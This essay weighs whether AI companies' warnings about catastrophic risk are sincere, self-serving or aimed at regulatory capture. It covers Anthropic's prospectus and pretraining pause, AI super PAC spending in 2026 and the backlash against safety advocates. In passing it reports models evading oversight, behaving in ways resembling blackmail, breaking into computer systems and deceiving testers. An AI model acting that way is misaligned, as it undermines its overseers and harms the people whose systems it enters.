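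American companies must publish a prospectus before they first sell shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that risks took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. But the risk section for Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers, which are not generally seen as a threat to civilization, was 50,400 words long. Shareholders can sue over a danger that a company left out, so its lawyers have a reason to list everything.

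Much of what Anthropic listed makes poor advertising for a customer such as a bank deciding whether to let Anthropic's model write its software. Anthropic wrote that its models are getting better at evading oversight, that AI models including its own have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that four of them broke into real computer systems during tests. It also warned that misbehaving models could undermine its own safety research, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

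The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, thought the prospectus was too calm. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of controlling its models as fairly ordinary, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Mills, who called the same risk factors the wildest in history, was comparing them with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz was comparing them with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic played down the risk when it addressed investors, which is the opposite of what the advertising argument implies.

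Anthropic's warnings about its own products didn't put investors off. Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, reported that the company priced its shares at $83 in November, above the $70 to $78 it had planned. This shows that investors tolerated the warnings, but not that they paid extra for them, since they had other reasons to buy, such as the company's rapid growth.

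Anthropic's shares also jumped on November 30, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model for the sake of safety. They rose about 7% at the open, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) put the day's gain at 11.4%, to $102.32. The jump is weaker evidence that investors reward caution than it appears, because the price was already swinging widely. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that it had dipped below $83 the week before. The EconoTimes figures imply a close of about $92 on the previous trading day, so the shares had already recovered by about a tenth before Amodei published anything. Nolan also reports a rumor, which spread that weekend, that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Some experts dismissed it, but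 investors who believed it had a reason to buy unrelated to the delay.

There is less evidence about customers. Anthropic's caution lost it one very large buyer, the federal government. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to allow every lawful military use of its models, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic told investors that other customers might delay or cancel purchases because of the dispute. Trump was responding to a refusal rather than a warning, but Anthropic's reputation for caution comes from both.

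Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that "sometimes there is also a similar dynamic for customers, or for media". This suggests a more plausible version of the advertising argument, in which the company is selling its own trustworthiness rather than the power of AI in general. That works only if the danger seems real, because people have little reason to prefer a careful company if carelessness is harmless. For this reason, Quartz described an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 as partly "a positioning statement". This kind of advertising also gives the company some reason to take more care than its rivals, because its reputation for care is valuable only while people believe that it does.

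### Models too dangerous to release

As early as February 2019, some researchers accused OpenAI of warning about a product to get publicity. The company had announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text in plausible English, and said it would withhold the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. The decision brought far more headlines than the program would probably have received otherwise. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the complete model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

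GPT-2 looks harmless now, and OpenAI's warning about it was too strong. The warning may still have been sincere, since nobody had experience with such a program and it is reasonable to start carefully when unsure about a danger. But OpenAI sold no products at the time, so it lost no revenue by withholding GPT-2.

Anthropic has much more to lose by withholding a model in 2026, though the publicity may be just as good as it was in 2019. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has paused the launch of new models, among other voluntary measures. A company that depends on selling access to its latest model loses income every week that it holds one back.

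### Do they distract from present harms?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the distraction argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that if extinction becomes a global priority, surveillance, disinformation and the effect of AI on workers will get less attention than they should, because governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose.

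They don't claim that anyone planned this. Their argument gives a reason to suspect companies only if we also assume that complaints about present harms cause AI companies more trouble than fear of extinction does, so they talk about extinction to change the subject. One of them, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. He was telling people to worry less about extinction, and his employer would benefit if they did.

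If warnings about extinction distract people from AI's other harms, people who hear them should worry less about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how much the groups worried about different dangers.

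The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that Hoes called extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. She evidently didn't want to help the people who warn about extinction, so sympathy for them is unlikely to explain the finding.

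But the experiments can't show what happens to legislators or funders. Survey participants can say they are very worried about ten things at once, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. Richards and colleagues were mainly concerned with these limits. Participants also spend only a few minutes with the headlines, far less than the public spent with the COVID-19 coverage that crowded other risks out of the news.

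Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think that talk of extinction has already drawn lawmakers away from present harms. They reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. One of their examples of political influence is a 2023 speech in which European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a campaign group's warning about extinction. Another is SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. These examples show that lawmakers listened, but not which bills they would otherwise have passed. The European Union's AI Act suggests that lawmakers can address both present harms and extreme risks, since it regulates present uses such as AI in hiring as well as the most powerful general models.

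An experiment on campaign messages gives the distraction argument some indirect support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that among 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. A company that wanted the public to stay passive might therefore prefer a debate about extinction to one about unemployment. But such a company would keep quiet about jobs, and Amodei's September essay lists "serious economic disruption" among the main dangers, next to loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

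### Do they shut out rivals?

Alexander, whose reply to these suspicions comes below, considers regulatory capture the most popular of them. It depends on three premises:

1. Licenses, safety tests and audits cost a small company almost as much as a large one.
2. Large companies have more influence over how officials write and apply the rules.
3. Frightened voters and politicians are more willing to pass such rules.

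An established company can gain from a rule that applies to everyone if the rule burdens smaller competitors more. Audits that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue and half at one with $100 million. A company with this motive can be expected to ask for rules that weigh most on newcomers and resist those that weigh on itself. It would also want one national law that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits in return for compliance.

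OpenAI's record only partly fits the view that AI companies call for regulation to burden their rivals. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models, and signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The following month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, which would have brought strict obligations. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and made companies liable for some harms. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it spared small companies. Altman's company fought particular rules while he asked for regulation in general. This is a good reason to doubt his request, but OpenAI's opposition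 looks more like a wish to avoid obligations than a plan to burden rivals.

Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 too, and after the legislature weakened it, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Its positions since then have been even less consistent with regulatory capture. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposal to block state AI laws with no federal law to replace them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that any federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" for the states, and that companies that comply with it should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agreed on both points.

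Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the release of a model, or even its use inside the company that built it, if the risk is unacceptable. Anthropic has unusually little reason to expect favors from the officials who would hold this power. It has lost its federal customers and is fighting in court against a Defense Department decision to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. Amodei did ask for a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions, as the head of any company would. Still, given this conflict, the proposal is probably not an attempt to capture the regulator.

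Two of his other proposals fit the suspicion better. One is to limit exports of advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's most important competitors. His stated reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and someone with no stake in an AI company could believe this too. But the policy would benefit Anthropic just as much whether or not he believes it.

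Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing across the industry would give companies time to make their models safer "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, and Karpf had already pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. But a leader sincerely worried about safety would make the same proposal, since a company that slows alone may hand the lead to someone less careful.

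A better test is the kind of limit a company prefers. The AI Futures Project wants the government to cap the computing power that companies may use for research on improving AI. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. A cap is simple and would bind the leading companies at once, while his rule leaves more room to argue about whether the safety improvements are good enough. He may have sound reasons, but his rule would also burden Anthropic less.

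### Scott Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, calls all three explanations "clearly false". He argues that experts without ties to big AI companies are just as worried as those with ties, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

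He cites a 2024 survey as evidence that independent experts agree. More than half of the 1,580 AI researchers surveyed, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both began warning the public in 2023. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Other people left AI companies so they could warn about the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

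Warnings from people outside the AI companies are strong evidence against the claim that those companies invented the danger. Hinton is a weaker example than Bengio because he had worked at Google for ten years, though by resigning he gave up the connection that might have biased him. The former employees add less, since many of them, like Coxon, feared AI before they joined. LeCun is the hardest case for the argument that companies warn about AI to advertise it, because he has an AI company to promote and doesn't use such warnings.

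A company can advertise its products with a worry that it didn't invent. Independent experts also see a risk from AI, which gives people a reason to take it seriously whatever Anthropic's motives. Their agreement leaves open whether Anthropic exaggerates the risk.

Most of Alexander's evidence about the leaders concerns Amodei. In October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a discussion about AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI. A record of it is 62 pages long. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped that they could cooperate. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI companies under an international body. Hedley said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise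 more money and win. Altman also expressed fear of AI months before he helped to found OpenAI, writing in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

Amodei's fear of AI dates from 2013, so he can't have adopted it to raise the price of shares that didn't exist until 2026. He wanted companies to coordinate in 2017, when he worked for a company he didn't run, and he wanted it again in September 2026. This is some evidence that he doesn't favor coordinated pacing just because it would protect Anthropic's lead.

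An executive who has sincerely feared AI for 13 years still decides when to say so, whom to tell, whose accidents to use as examples and which solution to recommend. His company's interests can influence those choices without making him say anything he doesn't believe. Amodei published his second essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. His September essay took its main example of misbehaving AI agents from OpenAI, his largest rival, although he added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. He has also concluded that the right response to the danger is to build the technology carefully, which is what his company does.

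Belief that AI is dangerous and a financial interest in AI may also have a common cause. Someone who thought in 2013 that AI would become powerful enough to be dangerous also had a reason to think it would become valuable, and to start a company. People who run AI companies may therefore be more alarmed than other executives because of a selection effect, rather than because money changed their minds.

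Alexander appeals to common sense when he claims that the plots would be foolish. Companies usually hide the dangers of their products because people who fear a product want to restrict it, and AI companies' warnings have made people want to restrict AI. Senators have quoted the warnings when attacking the industry, Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction, had declared that Anthropic wasn't a safe company.

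Raising alarm about AI can benefit one company even if it harms the industry. Suppose the alarm leads to rules that cost each of five companies $2 billion, while the company that raised it gains $3 billion through better recruits, more customers and a better reputation. The industry loses $7 billion overall, but that company comes out $1 billion ahead. These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether Anthropic's gain is larger than its share of the cost. Still, the argument that companies would be foolish to raise alarm about their own products is stronger against the claim that they all conspire to do so than against the claim that one company does so out of self-interest.

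Alexander is right that the evidence doesn't support a plot. But none of his three arguments rules out the more modest suspicion that an interest affects what a sincere person emphasizes. That suspicion is much harder to test, and the prospectus suggests that a company's interests may sometimes lead it to say less.

### Six weeks without pretraining

Warnings are easy to make, so what Amodei and Anthropic have given up is better evidence of how seriously they take the danger. In September he proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies jointly limit the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement that includes China. Anthropic committed itself only to letting in the evaluators. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest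 of the industry did.

In his essay of November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. He said that no incident had caused the delay, and Anthropic may extend it. The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a similar rule for the whole industry, with a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which would slow recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help to build their successors.

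Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The estimate is small because Anthropic stopped only the pretraining run. Its researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so most of the progress continues.

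Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the effect of the waiting periods. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
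| 14-day wait | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| Longer wait | 2 months to automated research, 3.5 to 5 months to white-collar AI (60 to 90 days) | 126 days (60 days) |

The estimates agree partly because they come from the same model, and they assume that a company applies the wait to every new AI model from now on. Lifland describes his figures as highly uncertain. He belongs to a group that wants AI research to stop as soon as possible, so he had little reason to flatter Anthropic, although he called the essay a step in the right direction. Even if the estimates are several times too low, the measures would provide much less time than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

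The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometers an hour. After the first essay, he thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström revised that speed to 85.

The forecasts measure how much the delay helps the world, not how much business Anthropic loses. A rival that releases a better model six weeks before Anthropic might permanently win customers from it, even if the pause delays dangerous AI by only three days. If researchers lose almost no progress during the pause, Anthropic may lose almost no business and still gain a reputation for restraint.

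Outsiders can't yet tell whether Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is genuine. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some new models and needed the computers for later stages of training anyway. Another noted that the pause would end at about the time the new Congress arrived. A third replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The rise in the share price doesn't settle the question, but it means that Amodei and other shareholders did not visibly lose money on the day of the announcement.

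Anthropic's staff transfers are harder to explain as publicity. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Few newspaper readers will remember this, and the employees can't improve the next model while doing other work. The transfers could still serve the business, because customers want secure models and better security helps stop thieves from copying the company's most valuable product.

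The prospectus gives a reason to watch what happens after January. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI take over more and more of its own research, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei writes that full self-improvement, without human intervention or understanding, would be dangerous for any company to attempt. Anthropic can follow the plan and heed the warning only if it stops somewhere between using AI to speed up its research and handing the research over. A 14-day wait rules out almost none of the steps between the two.

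## Organizations that play AI risk down

A company can profit from warning about AI if customers and recruits value its caution, but much of the industry would profit from a calmer public. If voters demand limits on development, venture capitalists who own shares in AI companies would lose money, and the companies would have to pay for tests and audits and could face more lawsuits. Forlini reports that the Trump administration opposes regulation because it fears losing ground to China and because a slowdown could bring down the stock market, which AI shares have lifted.

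OpenAI's leaders have supported both sides of the debate over AI risk. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the 2023 statement on extinction and in September 2026 supported finding ways to pace AI development. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for light regulation. They gave their own money, so the donation doesn't establish what the company wants.

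Not everyone who opposes regulation thinks AI is safe. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that the billionaires who fund pro-AI groups say they are trying to keep the United States from losing to China. Someone could accept that as a reason not to slow down and still believe that AI might kill everyone. Other opponents attack the motives of the people who warn about AI, which doesn't show how large the danger is either. Only opponents who claim that the danger is small have to answer the evidence about it.

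### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs provided most of the AI-related money in the 2026 congressional elections. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. They publicly report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants one national AI law that overrides state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one committee for Democrats and one for Republicans.

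Public First also depends on the industry for money. Citation Needed, a project by the writer Molly White that tracks technology companies' political money, names Anthropic as Public First's main funder and notes that critics suspect the company of wanting rules that would help its business. The table gives Citation Needed's figures from July 2026, except for the last row, which comes from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

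| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Affiliated nonprofit that can keep its donors secret | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Raised by its super PACs | $75.8 million | $9.2 million |
| Spent on campaigns | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
| Spent on one New York primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Alex Bores |

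Public First appears to have spent more than it raised, probably because super PACs must report large campaign expenses within a day or two but donations only monthly or quarterly. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million and that Anthropic gave its nonprofit millions on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections. This condition has a limited effect because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its remaining donations on campaigns.

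*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by election day. That total combines both networks and several smaller groups. A few days earlier, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reported over $29 million from groups that promote AI and $21 million from groups skeptical of it. The counts probably differ because researchers classify the groups differently. Neither includes nonprofits that don't report their spending. Even so, the industry's opponents were not badly outspent, and in the New York primary they spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

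Bores, a state legislator, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Leading the Future came to support the law after the governor pressed lawmakers to weaken its reporting rules and penalties, but it still opposed Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry didn't obviously gain an ally. By Sledge's count, the networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, more than 40% of their spending in the primaries.

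Leading the Future then became more cautious. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Public anger about data centers had made the industry's support a liability. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews won after calling her Republican opponent "Data Center Darline."

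The table lists the results of some close races. Besides Sataua, the figures come from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a data center group: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
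| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter rules: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
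| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |
| Ohio and Kansas, Senate | Tomorrow Together, which wants stricter rules: $2.5 million against Jon Husted and Roger Marshall | Both lost |

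Counting the New York primary, Leading the Future and Public First each got the result they wanted in two of their five races here. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance got the results they wanted in all three of their races, but they were opposing Republicans in an election that went badly for the party. Backing candidates in safe seats would improve the networks' records without showing influence, because those candidates would have won anyway. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

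The advertisements often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat because he had "fought back against MAGA", while another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A group that wants weak rules can help elect friendly lawmakers with ads about other subjects instead of persuading people that AI is safe. This weakens the social response to a hazard without changing what people hear about it.

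Innovation Council Action, another group that opposes strict rules, promised in March 2026 to spend $100 million on the elections. The money never appeared, according to Hashim's *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (2026). The group set up a super PAC but dissolved it without raising or spending anything. The group itself is a nonprofit, with different filing requirements from a super PAC, and it planned to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two of its three directors are the president and the chief operating officer of Craft Ventures, an investment firm founded by David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI. Craft says it isn't a donor and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in their own time.

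### The reaction of September 2026

On September 14, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning, Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" on social media and said the hoax was the idea of AI destroying the world. He compared it to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). The comparison weakens his claim, because the central forecasts of global warming have proved roughly right.

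*"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. One possible answer is sincere fear. Sacks offered another when he warned that companies calling for a government-led slowdown were attempting regulatory capture, an argument Innovation Council Action repeated. As the founder of an investment firm, Sacks would have a reason to oppose a slowdown even if the companies were sincere.

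Pentagon officials attacked effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Forlini quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, calling its ideology "dangerous". The Pentagon was also fighting Anthropic in court, so its officials had a reason to attack a movement close to the company, whatever they thought about the risk of human extinction from AI.

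Effective altruists are an easy political target because about 70% of them lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, and some have argued for open borders. Attacks on the movement encourage conservatives to see worry about AI as a left-wing belief. That could do more lasting damage to cooperation on AI rules than to the movement.

A year earlier, Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had separately alleged that some AI safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). Safety groups replied that the industry was trying to intimidate its critics.

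No poll shows that public concern fell after Trump's posts. Forlini thinks it grew, and cites the *Politico* poll on the risk of AI destroying humanity. In a CNN poll that Rouhandeh cites, more than 75% had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. Neither poll is reported with an earlier result for the same question, so they can't show whether concern rose or fell. Polling by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, suggested that AI's importance to the public had grown more in one week than in the previous year. But that week included Coxon's warning, Amodei's essay and the backlash, and people can pay more attention to a subject without becoming more worried about it.

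By denying the danger, Trump also told people about it, and some who had missed Coxon's posts would have learned from him that insiders feared extinction. But concern might have grown faster if he had said nothing. On November 3, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan, but many were probably thinking of their electricity bills.

### Who was behind the backlash?

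Johnston (2026), who is involved in the dispute, wrote the most detailed study of the backlash, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* He wanted to know whether the attacks on safety advocates were honest skepticism or a coordinated campaign. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", associating AI safety with the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary.

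Each line of attack spiked right after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's September essay. Johnston found that much of the activity came from overlapping groups of accounts: the White House, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, the anti-regulation group Alliance for the Future, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to the White House. He concludes that people close to the industry were largely responsible for promoting the narrative.

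His method can show that these accounts were active, but not what share of the critics they were. He chose the accounts because they promoted the attacks, and professional campaign organizations post far more than ordinary people. If 1,000 people each posted one criticism of AI safety groups and 20 professional accounts posted 100 each, the professionals would write two-thirds of the posts but be about 2% of the critics. A random sample of everyone who criticized safety groups that month would give a better estimate of how many had ties to the industry.

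The timing is even weaker evidence of coordination, because Coxon's posts spread so widely that critics would have responded at the same time whether or not anyone had organized them. Safety advocates' accounts would presumably show a spike in the same days. Parker Thayer's suspicion of the accounts that first spread Coxon's posts rests on the same reasoning, and quick reactions are weak evidence of a plot in both cases.

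Shared wording would be better evidence, especially if it is unusual or contains the same mistakes. Johnston looked for this in an earlier article, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), and found suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. He inferred that someone was coordinating them. A contract or payment record would be more convincing still, because influencers also copy each other.

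Johnston acknowledges that the backlash included prominent critics with no known ties to the industry, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams. Some were on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismisses safety fears as industry hype. Johnston also concedes that well-funded groups are promoting fear of AI and that they deserve skepticism too.

He has a stake in the argument. He founded the Midas Project, a group that campaigns to hold AI companies accountable and runs Model Republic, the newsletter that published his analysis. OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025 during its legal fight with Elon Musk. His group gains if the public decides that the backlash is an industry campaign. Readers can check his list of accounts, but without his data they will find it harder to verify his judgments about which posts counted as attacks and which commentators had ties.

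### Research that companies held back

Companies can also lower the perceived risk of a product by not publishing what their staff find. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy, according to four people familiar with the matter. One of its economists, Tom Cunningham, had left in September, writing in a parting message that the economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

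Kwon told staff after the departure that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them, because it was releasing the technology. The company said its economists did rigorous work, and that it had hired its first chief economist and expanded what the team studied. Both accounts could be partly true, because a team can publish more papers while its managers discourage the ones that would embarrass the company.

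The disputes at Meta in 2025 were about social media and virtual reality, not AI, but they show how hard it is for outsiders to judge such complaints. In September, current and former employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on the safety of children using its virtual reality headsets. They said a manager had ordered the deletion of a recorded interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Meta called the accusations a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in virtual reality since the start of 2022, and that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from young children without a parent's consent.

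In November, court filings by American school districts revealed a 2020 Meta project in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and didn't publish the result. A company spokesman said the method was flawed because people who already believed Facebook was bad for them might feel better when they stopped using it. That is a real weakness, since participants in such a study know which group they are in. But the filings quoted an employee who compared withholding the result to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

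As with the water agency, the question is whether Meta would also have held back an equally flawed study with a reassuring result. Suppose a company completes 20 equally good studies, of which ten find harm and ten don't. If it publishes nine of the reassuring ones and three of the others, 75% of the published studies will show no harm, and every one of them could be accurate. If companies registered their studies in advance, as medical researchers register drug trials, outsiders could detect the bias by counting the studies that never appeared.

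These disputes suggest that a company can discourage inconvenient research without ordering anyone to lie, and that outsiders usually learn about it from former employees or a lawsuit. None of the disputes involved research on extinction risk, so they don't show that AI companies are hiding evidence of that risk.

### Skeptics with no obvious stake

Some of the best arguments against alarm come from people who would gain little from a weaker response to AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compared AI to electricity and the internet. It argued that a technology changes the world only as fast as people and organizations adopt it, which usually takes decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to develop ordinary safeguards, such as audits, limits on what systems may access and backups for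 when they fail. Narayanan and Kapoor considered catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of AI's risks. They also warned that restricting the technology to a few companies would concentrate power.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor aren't perfectly disinterested. They had written a skeptical book, *AI Snake Oil*, so a change of mind would have been awkward for them. But they had no evident financial interest in AI companies, and their proposals include rules that companies might dislike.

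The argument that slow adoption limits AI's risks is weaker if AI can do great harm without people's cooperation. Hospitals and banks can decide how quickly to use AI models, so the argument works well for mistakes in medicine or lending. It works less well for agents that break into other people's computers, as some did in 2026, because the owners of those computers never chose to adopt them. Rapid progress in AI's abilities has undercut much of the case made by skeptics who expected those abilities to stall, but it doesn't refute an argument about adoption.

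Other skeptics object that theories of AI takeover make predictions only about future superintelligent systems, so nothing today's systems do could count against them, which would be a serious fault in a scientific theory. People who warn about AI reply that current models already deceive their testers and resist oversight in some experiments. But for this to count as a successful prediction, they would have to say beforehand what a safe model would do, and accept good behavior as evidence against their theories.

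The skeptics' lack of a stake doesn't make these arguments right, and an industry with a stake can be right or wrong. The nanotechnology industry, which had an obvious interest in the matter, correctly doubted that Magic Nano contained nanoparticles, while tobacco companies with an equally obvious interest falsely denied that cigarettes caused cancer.

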